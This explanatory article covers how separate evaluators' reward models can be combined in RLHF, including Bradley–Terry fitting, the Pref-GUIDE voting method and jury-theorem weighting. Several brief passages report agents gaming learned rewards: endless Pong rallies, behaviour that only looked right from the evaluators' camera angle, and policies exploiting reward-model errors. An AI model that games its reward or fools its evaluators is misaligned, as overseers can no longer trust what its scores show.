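# Combining many evaluators' reward models into one consensus reward

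## Learning a reward from people who judge differently

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer, so that engineers can train an AI system to score highly. People compare examples of the system's behaviour, and a training program fits the function to their choices. Here, "evaluators" means the people who make these comparisons, who are also called annotators, raters, labellers or teachers in the literature.

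The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward. A programmer normally writes the rule that sets the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A person can recognise a clean table much more easily than define one. The rule would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version often produces behaviour that satisfies the rule but not the person.

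Researchers had been inferring goals from preferences since at least 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Learning rewards from comparisons with deep neural networks began with the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. About 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour to answer, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists safety training and personalisation among the areas where human preferences remain central.

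A reward learned from one evaluator's judgements also reflects that evaluator's mistakes and biases. One way to depend less on any single evaluator is to fit a separate reward model to each one, have the models vote on the same pairs of behaviours, and train a consensus reward on the results.

### From a comparison to a trained agent

In the 2017 experiments, an evaluator watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. A typical answer took three to five seconds. The evaluator could also call the clips equally good. If the evaluator said the clips could not be compared, the program discarded the pair. For a chatbot, the evaluator compares two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips.

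Each answer becomes a preference label: 1 if the evaluator prefers the first behaviour, 0 if they prefer the second, 0.5 if they prefer neither. The next step needs an assumption about how labels relate to rewards. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

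Here r(A) is the reward of the whole clip, the sum of the scores for its individual moments. If the two clips have equal rewards, the evaluator has a 50% chance of picking A. That chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly gives the odds that one beats the other. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary.

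Training then looks for scores that make the recorded labels likely. For a pair with label y and predicted chance P, the program computes the cross-entropy loss

$$-\left[\,y \ln P + (1-y)\ln(1-P)\,\right]$$

and adjusts the reward model to make the total over all pairs as small as possible. Suppose the model currently puts A ahead by 1. A label of 1 then costs 0.31 and a label of 0 costs 1.31, so the surprising label hurts about four times as much. The pull on the gap is simply y − P: the expected label widens it with a force of 0.27, and the contrary label narrows it with a force of 0.73. A label of 0.5 pulls the gap towards zero.

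If one evaluator sees the same pair a hundred times and picks A in 73 of them, the fitted reward gap is almost exactly 1. A perfectly consistent evaluator reveals only which behaviour is better, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, while a noisy one also reveals by how much. But the fit is the same if a hundred people judge the pair once each and 73 of them pick A, so it doesn't show whether the choices came from one hesitant person or a divided crowd.

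The last step is to train the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm does this, using the reward model's score in place of the missing reward. Christiano and colleagues ran the whole process at once, so the agent acted while evaluators compared new clips and the reward model updated. When they gathered comparisons only at the start, the results could be strange. In the video game Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured part of the goal, and the policy pursued only that part. A policy can pursue an evaluator's errors in the same way, because a policy trained hard on a score tends to find the places where the score is wrong.

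### Why evaluators disagree

Disagreement is common even among careful people. Kaufmann and colleagues report that in language-model projects, researchers judging summaries agreed with each other about 73% of the time, as did hired evaluators who had passed a screening test and were comparing answers to instructions. Some disagreement would appear even if everyone had the same reward in mind. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an evaluator picks the higher-reward option with probability 0.73 when the gap is 1 (the match with the agreement rate is a coincidence). Two evaluators with identical rewards would then choose the same side with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. A split between two people is therefore weak evidence that they want different things. It can come from random slips, drift in one person's standard, a personal bias, or a real difference in what people want.

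Random slips show up when the same person answers the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past, and ten of them came back three days later to repeat 75 comparisons. They chose the same side 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight, roughly as Bradley–Terry predicts, although ten people is a small sample. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, cites a study in which people answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

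The plain formula implies that errors vanish as the gap grows, but tired people sometimes press the wrong button even when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random. Another common fix multiplies the gap by a rationality coefficient, a number that is high for a consistent evaluator and near zero for one who guesses.

Independent slips are the easiest error to remove because they cancel as labels accumulate, but some slips may shift ratings in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found one evaluator who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which looks like pure noise. But in a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of the evaluators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Part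 of this gap could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the pattern is real, averaging in the careless answers makes the result more permissive as well as noisier.

Drift is a change in the evaluator's own standard. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, studied people who rated a game-playing agent live while it learned. They suspected that evaluators reward an agent for exploring early on but penalise the same behaviour later, once they expect results. In the recordings, they found near-identical stretches of play, far apart in time, that the same person had rated very differently. Random rating errors would produce the same pattern, so this is better evidence of inconsistency than of drift in particular.

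Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions may shift what evaluators prefer. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements yet. The statistical part of their argument holds whether or not the hypothesis is correct. If the shifts are independent and centred on a stable preference, they act like extra noise and their effect on the average shrinks as the dataset grows, but shifts that persist in one direction stay in the average however many labels a company buys.

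A personal bias is a consistent deviation from the intended reward. Asking the same evaluator again will not reveal it, because a biased evaluator can give the same answer every time. For instance, Xu and Jurgens cite work that ties agreeableness and conscientiousness to lenient ratings. In a group, a lenient evaluator and a harsh one can offset each other. A shared bias, an error that most evaluators make in the same direction, is more dangerous because it does not cancel out. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two examples. People judging chatbot answers tend to favour assertive ones over factual ones, since facts are hard to check without outside help. In an earlier control experiment, an agent learned a behaviour that looked right only from the evaluators' camera angle, so adding more evaluators with the same view would not have helped.

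People also disagree because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which three to five people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. They found opposed preferences on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting slight preferences. They then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most frequent cause, at 38% and 44%. Errors in the answers, which some evaluators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to only 14% and 24%. Over three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt open to several readings. Experts also disagree in this way, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement among experts who rated mental-health answers to their differing professional frameworks.

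A good method of combining evaluators should remove errors such as slips, drift and personal bias, but a real difference in what people want may not be an error. If 60% of users like short answers and 40% like long ones, averaging won't reveal a correct length, and a method that treats the 40% as mistaken overrules them. *NUTMEG* (2025) raises this objection to older techniques that estimate each evaluator's competence. These techniques take the consensus as correct, so they risk removing valid minority views along with the noise.

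The line between bias and difference is not always sharp, because a preference is a bias only relative to an intended reward. A taste for long answers is a bias if the developer wants brevity, but a legitimate preference if the developer wants whatever users like. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a case in between. Asked which answer is more helpful, one evaluator looks for information, another for emotional support, and a third for something to act on. All three are sincere and consistent but interpret "helpful" differently, so the remedy is clearer instructions.

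### Where to combine evaluators

Between the first judgement and the finished reward there are four places to merge many people into one.

Pooling is the simplest method. The developer puts everyone's labels into one dataset, without recording who gave which, and fits a single reward model. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes this as the typical pipeline. *Differential Voting* (2026) treats it as implicit preference aggregation, in which the choice of loss function determines the kind of compromise reached. Pooling uses every label and doesn't require evaluators to judge the same items. But it gives more weight to evaluators who provide more labels, and the reward model must fit contradictory labels on similar behaviour without information about who gave them.

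A developer can instead have several people judge the same pair and combine their labels before training, usually by majority vote. A more elaborate method, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), alternates between estimating the true preferences and estimating how reliable each evaluator is. All such schemes need several paid judgements per pair, so the same budget covers fewer distinct pairs. They can't be used when each evaluator has watched a different agent.

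A developer can fit a separate reward model to each evaluator and then average the models' scores. This gets around the lack of overlap between evaluators, because each model can score behaviour that its evaluator never saw. Christiano and colleagues averaged a small group of reward models, normally three, but trained each on a random resample of the same comparisons, so the averaging smoothed out accidents of training rather than differences between people. They had to rescale each model's scores first because the zero point is arbitrary. When the models come from different people, the spread of the scores is also a problem. A more consistent evaluator chooses the same option more often, and the fit turns this into larger gaps between scores, so a large gap can reflect either a strong preference or consistent judgement.

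The last option is to let the evaluator-specific models vote, counting only which behaviour each one prefers. Suppose three models score A above B by 0.2, 0.3 and −2.0. The average is −0.5, which favours B, while the vote goes two to one for A. Whether the vote is an improvement depends on what the −2.0 represents. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) combines personalised reward models with social choice functions, which take everyone's rankings and return one winner. Ji and Chen use the vote to replace the original label on each pair, then train a new reward model on the replaced labels. Evaluators need not have judged any pair in common, but each model has to predict what its evaluator would have said about behaviour that person never watched, and a wrong prediction adds a vote the evaluator would not have cast.

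## How separate reward models vote on the same behaviour

Ji and Chen built their voting method, Pref-GUIDE, on GUIDE, an earlier system in which a person coaches an agent while it plays a game. They reused recordings from the *GUIDE* study (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), in which 50 adults with no training in the tasks each coached a separate agent in three games: bowling, a maze treasure hunt, and hide-and-seek with the agent as the seeker.

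The coach hovered a mouse over a window to show how well the agent was doing, and the program recorded a number between −1 and 1 about twice a second. It shifted the numbers back by one second (two in bowling) to allow for the coach's reaction time. Then it added them to the game's own reward, so the feedback changed what the agent did next. Ji and Chen use recordings with five minutes of feedback per person for bowling and ten for each of the other games. After that, the coach stopped and a reward model supplied the feedback.

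In GUIDE, the reward model learned to predict the number the coach gave each moment of play. Pref-GUIDE instead trains the model on comparisons, then puts those comparisons to a vote among all 50 people's models.

### From mouse movements to preference labels

Ji and Chen derive the comparisons from scores, because nobody in the experiment compared two clips. Each score applies to a clip of three consecutive images and the agent's actions. Ten successive clips form a five-second window. The program compares all 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of clips in the window, and the clip with the higher score wins. If the two scores differ by less than 5% of the feedback range, the pair gets a label of 0.5. On a scale from −1 to 1 the threshold is 0.1, so scores of 0.60 and 0.55 count as a tie. The window then moves forward by one clip, and the program repeats the comparisons.

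The short window deals with drift in a coach's scoring. If a coach becomes stricter halfway through and scores everything 0.4 lower, a model that predicts the scores themselves has two different targets for the same behaviour. The coach almost always scores two clips from the same five seconds by the same standard, so the shift cancels when the program compares them.

Comparisons also remove differences in how people use a scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a study of rating habits in reward modelling, describes evaluators who stretch the scale, compress it or start from a different baseline. These habits don't change which of two items gets the higher score, but they can change which pairs count as ties. Someone who only moves the mouse between −0.2 and 0.2 will produce many more ties than someone who uses the whole window, unless the program calculates the 5% tie margin from the range each person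 used.

Ten minutes of coaching gives about 1,200 scores, which form 10,755 distinct pairs. The evaluators in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues would have judged 120 to 200 pairs in that time. But the 10,755 labels contain no more information than the 1,200 scores they come from. One careless score affects up to 18 pairs, because the program compares each clip with nine neighbours on each side.

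Because the windows overlap, two adjacent clips appear together in nine windows, while clips at opposite ends of a window appear together only once. If the program keeps the repeats, pairs of clips that are very close in time get most of the weight, and timing errors matter most for those pairs. A coach who reacts half a second later than the assumed delay gives each score to the wrong clip. Zhang and colleagues chose the delays after trying the games themselves and applied the same ones to everybody. The 0.5 labels reduce the effect of these errors, since scores half a second apart are often nearly equal.

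The method also never compares clips more than four and a half seconds apart. Suppose an agent is stuck in a corner for a long stretch, with a steady score of −0.9, and later spends a long stretch closing in on the treasure, with a steady score of 0.9. Every pair of clips within each stretch is a tie, so the model can learn that the second stretch is better only from the moments when the score was changing and from any similarity it finds between those moments and the rest.

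Ji and Chen then fit one Bradley–Terry reward model to each person's pairs. An agent can train directly on that model, and they call this version Pref-GUIDE Individual. Voting adds a second pass over the same clips.

### Fifty votes on one pair

In the second pass, the program sets the coach's scores aside. It takes each pair of clips again and has every evaluator-specific model score both. With S models, the vote of model j on clips A and B is

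$$v_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_j(A) - r_j(B) \ge \delta \\ 0.5 & \text{if } |r_j(A) - r_j(B)| < \delta \\ 0 & \text{if } r_j(A) - r_j(B) \le -\delta \end{cases}$$

and the new label is the average of the votes, $y = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j v_j$. The symbol δ is the no-preference threshold.

Suppose 34 of the 50 models favour A, 10 favour B and 6 score the two within δ of each other. The label is (34 + 3) / 50 = 0.74. Each tie counts as half a vote, which pulls the label slightly towards 0.5. Without the ties, it would be 34 / 44, or 0.77. The coach who watched these clips has only one of the 50 votes, and it comes from the coach's model rather than the original scores. The pair can therefore be relabelled in favour of A even if the coach clearly preferred B.

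The last step is to train a new reward model on the vote shares with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which works with fractions as well as with 0 and 1. A label of 0.74 pulls the model's predicted probability towards 74%, whereas a majority label would pull it towards 100%. The agent then continues learning from the new model.

In Algorithm 2, the pseudocode in the appendix, a model that puts A ahead adds exactly 1 to the count, whether the margin is 0.2 or 20. The program therefore does not average the sizes of the predicted rewards, although the main text's description of the votes as "averaged and then normalized" could suggest that it does.

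Scale still affects the vote through the threshold δ, which was defined as a share of the feedback range but is applied here to differences between learned rewards, which are in other units. If δ stays at 0.1, a model casts a half vote whenever its predicted chance of A is between 47.5% and 52.5%. Inconsistent coaches tend to produce models with smaller reward differences, so their models would cast more half votes. This would give consistent coaches slightly more influence on the direction of the label, although nothing in the paper suggests that Ji and Chen intended it.

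Algorithm 2 takes one set of recordings and returns one reward model. Ji and Chen do not say whether they ran it once on everybody's recordings or 50 times, once on each person's. The second seems more likely. Algorithm 2 uses the same notation for its input as the one-person algorithm. They also tested an alternative that pooled everyone's data into a single model and "used this reward model for every evaluator's continual training", which they would have had little reason to point out if the voting method also produced a single shared model. However, one passage refers to "the final reward model", which could mean there was only one. If they ran the algorithm once per person, they produced 50 consensus rewards, all with the same voters but each trained only on data from one person's agent playing.

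It is also unclear which reward models vote in some of the experiments. Ji and Chen report results for all 50 coaches and for the 15 who did best on a set of cognitive tests, such as mentally rotating shapes. Algorithm 2 does not specify S, the number of models that vote. The method section sets it to 50 and mentions no exception, which would mean that all 50 models vote even when the results cover only 15 agents. But the discussion compares a reward model "trained on just the Top 15" with one trained on everybody, which seems to imply a panel of 15. The difference matters because the two groups performed about equally well under voting. This would suggest that weaker coaches do little harm to a vote if the panels had 15 and 50 models, but it would be much less surprising if the same 50 models voted in both cases. The General Robotics Lab at Duke University has made the code public, so readers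 can check there which models voted.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) had already corrected labels in chatbot data before training, both by flipping labels that were probably wrong and by replacing them with soft labels. Either change reduced the harm from incorrect preferences, but soft labels did not help the reward model tell nearly equal answers apart. In Pref-GUIDE, the correction comes from a panel of models that each represent one person.

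### Judging behaviour that the evaluator never saw

The coaches in GUIDE never watched the same clips, because each coach's feedback trained a separate agent. For the treasure game, the 50 collections of play contain about 540,000 distinct pairs. Having all 50 coaches judge every pair would take more than 22,000 hours, even at three seconds per comparison, while the actual coaching for that game took a little over eight hours. Each coach's reward model is used to predict the judgements that coach didn't make.

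The drawback is that a reward model may have to extrapolate to behaviour its coach never judged. If a coach's agent never got near the treasure, the coach's model has no labels for clips in which the treasure is visible. It still scores those clips, but the score depends on accidents of training and on superficial likeness to clips the coach did judge. That vote counts as much as one from the model of a coach who watched dozens of such moments.

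If models from coaches who never saw similar play vote at random, they mostly pull the label towards 0.5. Suppose 20 of the 50 models come from coaches who did see similar play, and 90% of those favour A, while the other 30 split evenly. The expected label is then (18 + 15) / 50 = 0.66 instead of 0.90, which still favours A but makes the coaches look more divided than they are.

Blind votes that err in the same direction do more harm. All 50 models train on the same kind of images, probably with the same network design, so they may pick up the same shortcut. In the treasure game, the screen shows everything the agent has explored so far. Because coaches often rewarded exploration, a model could learn that a larger visible area means better play, and then score an agent that keeps exploring above one that goes straight to the treasure. If most of the models learned this, the vote would show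 strong agreement on a preference that few of the coaches hold. Recruiting more coaches would not remove this bias, because it comes from the training and not from the coaches.

There is little evidence on how well the models extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues plotted their feedback model's predictions on play it had not trained on and judged that it generalised well, but they gave only examples, not a rate of agreement. A direct test would show coaches clips from other people's agents and check how often each model's vote matches its coach's judgement. Ji and Chen report no such test, but they show that agents trained on the vote play well, which is indirect evidence that the votes are right often enough.

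Raj gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by fitting each person separately. The data are ratings of chatbot answers, from 0 to 100, by 1,394 people. Raj trained one shared reward model on everyone's preferences and used a straight line to convert its scores into ratings. With a single line for everybody, the typical error on new ratings was 25.5 points. A separate line for each person reduced it to 23.7. Pulling each person's line towards the average line reduced it further, to 23.3, and beat the purely individual fit for 77% of the people.

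How strongly each person's estimate is pulled toward the average depends on how informative the data are about that person. Let τ² be the real variation between people and V the variance of the error in one person's estimate. The person's own estimate then gets the weight τ² / (τ² + V), and the average gets the rest. If V is three times τ², the person's own estimate gets a weight of one quarter. Even a line with two adjustable numbers can therefore overfit one person's ratings, and a neural network has far more. The comparison is loose, because some people in Raj's data gave as few as six ratings and the coaches gave hundreds. Still, Pref-GUIDE fits each model alone, without pulling it toward an average, and relies on the other models to outvote the odd ones.

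*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* builds the sharing into the models themselves. It learns a small set of basis reward functions from everybody's comparisons, and represents each person as a weighted mixture of them:

$$R_n(x) = w_{n1}v_1(x) + w_{n2}v_2(x) + \dots + w_{nK}v_K(x)$$

Everyone shares the same functions v, and only the K weights are specific to person n. To add a new person, a developer fits K numbers instead of a whole network, and earlier work that the paper cites found that ten comparisons can be enough. Such a model is also better equipped to judge unfamiliar behaviour, because other people's comparisons helped to train the functions it mixes. However, the voters are less independent, because an error in a basis function affects the votes of everyone who gives that function weight. A person whose tastes the basis functions do not cover gets the nearest available mixture.

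### Votes compared with averaged scores

Averaging the models' scores can pick a different winner from a vote, and the tie threshold can change the winner again. Suppose four models put A ahead of B by 0.2 each, and a fifth puts B ahead by 5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each of the four gives A a 55% chance of winning, and the fifth gives it 0.7%.

| Way of combining the five models | Result | Choice |
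|---|---|---|
| Average the reward gaps | −0.84 | B |
| Average the predicted chances that A wins | 44% | B |
| Vote, with gaps under 0.1 as ties | 0.8 | A |
| Vote, with gaps under 0.3 as ties | 0.4 | B |

In the plain average, the fifth model outweighs the other four combined, so B wins. Averaging the predicted chances limits how much any one model can contribute, but B still wins narrowly because the other four prefer A only slightly. A wins the vote four to one. The last row shows that this result depends on the tie threshold. At 0.3, the four mild preferences become half votes, and the fifth model decides the outcome.

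The −5 could come from a strong preference or only from a consistent evaluator, because separately fitted rewards share no common scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the subject from a statistical perspective, describes the common practice of giving each evaluator a separate rationality coefficient β. The chance that evaluator j picks A is then

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_j\,(u_j(A) - u_j(B))}}$$

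where u is how much the evaluator values each clip. The choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in value. Suppose all five people feel equally strongly, with a difference of 1 in one direction or the other. If four of them answer erratically, with β = 0.2, and the fifth answers very consistently, with β = 5, the fitted gaps are exactly 0.2 and −5. Averaging would then give the fifth person 25 times the weight of each of the others. Extra weight for consistency is useful when the consistent person is also right, but a person with a firm bias is consistent too.

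Pref-GUIDE's labels make the size of the gaps even less dependable. An evaluator's random slips normally keep the fitted gap finite, but Pref-GUIDE labels each pair by a fixed rule. If a network can reproduce all of an evaluator's clear preferences, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow. A correct gap of 5 adds 0.007 to the loss, while a correct gap of 10 adds only 0.00005. Ties limit some of this growth, but otherwise the scale depends on when training stops and how strongly the program penalises large weights. A model with gaps of 5 may simply have trained for longer than a model with gaps of 0.2.

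The standard remedy is to rescale each model before averaging, as Christiano and colleagues did. Suppose the fifth model's typical gap across many clips is 5 and the others' is 0.2. After rescaling, the five gaps are +1, +1, +1, +1 and −1, so the average is +0.6 and A wins. If instead all five models have a typical gap of 1, the fifth model's gap of −5 is extreme for this pair. Rescaling leaves it at −5, and B wins. A rescaled average can therefore distinguish a model with a large scale from one with an unusually strong preference, which a vote cannot do.

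For rescaling to work, the models must score a common set of clips. Otherwise, a coach whose agent only wandered would have a narrow range of scores, and rescaling would inflate small differences within it. Rescaling also assumes that everybody cares equally about the task as a whole, since it gives a person who is nearly indifferent the same spread of scores as a person with strong views.

Plain averaging can also make training unstable. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, trained a group of reward models on simulated evaluators with different faults. On a walking task, the agent's performance fluctuated severely when they averaged the models' scores. They had better results with an average weighted by confidence. Each of their models first converts its input into a probability distribution, and training pushes that distribution towards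 a fixed standard one. When an input tells the model little, the distribution stays close to the standard. The distance from the standard, called the KL divergence, therefore serves as a measure of confidence, and the weight of model i is

$$G_i = \frac{e^{KL_i}}{\sum_j e^{KL_j}}$$

With three models at distances 1, 1 and 3, the third gets 79% of the weight. Xue and colleagues did not fit one model to each person, so their result does not show that confidence weighting would beat a vote among evaluators. It suggests a remedy for blind votes, since a model whose training data never included the treasure could receive less weight on clips that show it. This would fail if the model were far from the standard distribution on an unfamiliar input, because that distance would count as confidence.

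Voting avoids most of the problems with scales by discarding strength of preference, which is sometimes the most important information. For example, suppose a robot can carry a box in two ways, A and B. Four evaluators slightly prefer A because it is faster, but the fifth strongly prefers B because in A the robot's arm passes close to a person's head. A four-to-one vote for A is a bad result here, and averaging, despite its faults, would have selected B.

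Pref-GUIDE discards the strength of preferences twice. Zhang and colleagues designed the mouse interface to capture degrees of approval, because buttons for good, neutral and bad lose the values in between. The pairwise labels reduce these degrees to a win, a loss or a tie, and the vote then does the same to the gaps between the rewards each model assigns. The vote share is graded, but it measures how many models agree. The label is 1 if all 50 models slightly favour A, but 0.8 if 40 strongly favour A and 10 favour B.

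### The cost of one model per person

Training 50 separate models takes about as much training in total as a single pooled model with the same number of passes, because each sees only a fiftieth of the data. Voting takes little computation when the networks are small. Each model scores each clip only once, and the program can then compare any two clips by subtraction. For one coach's ten minutes in the treasure game, 50 models scoring 1,200 clips produce 60,000 scores. GUIDE's feedback model had a three-layer image encoder followed by another three layers, and Ji and Chen report that their experiments can run on a desktop computer with one ordinary graphics card.

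Training on the vote shares adds another round of fitting, or 50 more if each coach's recordings get their own consensus reward. After that, the agent needs only one reward model at each step, whereas averaging 50 models would mean running all 50 every time. The jury in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* also has to run many models repeatedly, because its members rank the candidate answers each time the system responds. The jury may be harder to exploit, since an answer has to satisfy many different models at once. An agent trained on a single consensus reward can exploit any errors in that model, including errors that none of the voting models made.

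For language models, one full reward model per person quickly becomes impractical. The shared model in Raj's study has about 7 billion parameters, so separate copies for all 1,394 people would total nearly 10 trillion. With shared basis functions, a developer stores the large network once and adds a few weights for each person.

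## When a vote is more accurate than its best voter: the probability theory

A vote can be more accurate than any of the people who take part in it. The classic result is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose five evaluators compare the same two clips, and each has a 70% chance of choosing the one with the higher intended reward. This percentage is the evaluator's reliability. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

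$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.837$$

The majority is right 83.7% of the time, although no individual evaluator is right more than 70% of the time. With 11 such evaluators, the majority is right 92% of the time, and with 51, more than 99%.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all evaluators are equally reliable, that each is right more than half the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Under those conditions, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. This is because two evaluators added to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the majority led by one vote. They then correct a wrong majority if both are right, and overturn a right one if both are wrong. If each evaluator is right 70% of the time, the helpful reversals outnumber the harmful ones by 7 to 3. If each is right less than half the time, harmful reversals are more common, and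 a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

An evaluator's reliability depends on the pair being compared as well as on the evaluator. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an evaluator is right 70% of the time when the gap between the two rewards is about 0.85. At a gap of 0.1, the evaluator is right only 52.5% of the time, and a majority of 51 such evaluators is right just 64% of the time. Voting therefore helps least on pairs with nearly equal rewards, where a wrong label also does the least harm.

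The theorem also assumes that one of the two clips really is better. *Objective Social Choice* (Pitis and Zhang, 2020) distinguishes voting to estimate a fact from voting to reach a compromise between people who want different things. The calculations here concern estimation. For cases where no independent fact exists, *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) suggests defining the correct choice as the one an infinitely large electorate would make. Under that definition, a bias that most people share would not count as an error.

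### Giving better evaluators more weight

When evaluators differ in quality, an equal vote can do worse than its best member. Take one expert who is right 90% of the time and four evaluators who are right 60% of the time. The majority is right if the expert is right and at least two of the others agree, or if the expert is wrong and at least three of the others are right:

$$0.9 \times 0.821 + 0.1 \times 0.475 = 0.786$$

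The vote is right 78.6% of the time, well below the expert's 90%. Adding more evaluators who are right 60% of the time would help only slowly. The group needs around thirty of them in total, plus the expert, for the majority to reach 90%.

A better rule gives more weight to more reliable evaluators, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Assume that A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. An evaluator with reliability p votes for A with probability p if A is better, and with probability 1 − p if B is better. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same number. If the evaluators err independently, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

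$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ is better})}{P(B \text{ is better})} = \sum_{j \text{ votes } A} w_j \;-\; \sum_{j \text{ votes } B} w_j, \qquad w_j = \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

If the total is positive, A is more likely to be the better clip. Choosing by the sign of the total always picks the more probable option, so no other rule based on the same votes can be right more often.

The expert's weight is ln 9, or 2.20. Each of the others has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41, so the four together have 1.62. The best policy is therefore to follow the expert even when all the others disagree. The odds that the expert is right are then still 9 × (2/3)⁴, or about 1.8 to 1, a 64% chance. Six evaluators with 60% accuracy could together outweigh the expert, but only if they were unanimous. All six would disagree with the expert so rarely that accuracy would rise only from 90% to 90.1%.

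Nitzan and Paroush derived these weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman reached the same result independently, then learned that researchers in pattern recognition had known the mathematics since the 1960s. In Shapley and Grofman's example, two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. An equal vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, and a weighted vote 92.7%. In the weighted vote, the two experts decide the outcome when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. Weaker evaluators can therefore make a group more accurate than its best member, provided they don't outvote the experts.

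An evaluator who guesses at random has a weight of zero. One who is right only 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B. Signed-trust methods try to learn such negative weights from data.

All this requires knowing how reliable each person is. If the supposed expert is right only 65% of the time, an equal vote among the same five people is more accurate, at 70%. Pref-GUIDE counts every model equally, which is reasonable when the developer has no information about reliability. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, suspected from work in progress that in large groups, even the best weights improve little on a simple majority.

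Whether a majority vote works depends on how skill is distributed. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, studied a crowd with a few perfect experts among people who guess. In a very large crowd, a majority vote works only if the number of experts grows faster than the square root of the crowd's size. If it grows more slowly, the random votes overwhelm the experts' votes and the majority is no more accurate than a coin flip. At the boundary, about 10 experts among 100 people, the majority is wrong roughly 16% of the time. Correct weighting would give the guessers' votes zero weight.

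One weight per person may also be too crude, because people know more about some behaviours than others. Pitis and Zhang work out the best weights when voters have observed each option a different number of times. If every voter reports an estimate of how much better A is than B, and all observations are equally noisy, the best weight is

$$w = \frac{c_A\, c_B}{c_A + c_B}$$

where c is the number of times the voter has observed each option. Someone who has seen both options ten times gets a weight of 5. Someone who has seen A 19 times and B once gets 0.95, despite having the same total experience. This formula applies to averaged estimates, not to votes, but the same reasoning suggests that a coach's model should have little influence on clips unlike any the coach judged.

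### Errors that evaluators share

Two evaluators can make the same mistake without ever meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists common causes such as shared evidence, shared concepts and shared working conditions. Evaluators who read the same instructions and watch through the same camera have all of these in common. It helps to split an evaluator's reward for a clip x into four parts:

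$$r_j(x) = r^*(x) + b(x) + d_j(x) + \varepsilon_j(x)$$

Here r* is the intended reward and b is the shared bias, the average deviation from r* among all the people who might have served as evaluators. The personal bias d is how evaluator j consistently differs from that average. The noise ε varies from one judgement to the next. The average over K evaluators is

$$\bar r(x) = r^*(x) + b(x) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j d_j(x) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \varepsilon_j(x)$$

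Averaging leaves the shared bias unchanged but shrinks the last two terms. If personal biases and noise are independent across evaluators, with variances σ_d² and σ_ε², the expected squared error is b² + (σ_d² + σ_ε²)/K. For example, if the shared bias is 0.5 and the personal biases and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, one judgement from one evaluator has a typical error of 1.5. Asking that same person repeatedly averages out the noise and lowers the error toward 1.12. Asking 50 different people once each lowers it to 0.54, but no number of people can bring it below 0.5.

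If the shared bias is large enough to reverse a preference, more votes make the result worse. Suppose A is better by 1, but the shared bias favours B by 1.5. If individual deviations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single evaluator picks A 31% of the time, but a majority of 51 evaluators picks A less than 1% of the time. A bias that raises both scores equally does no harm, because only the gap between them affects the vote.

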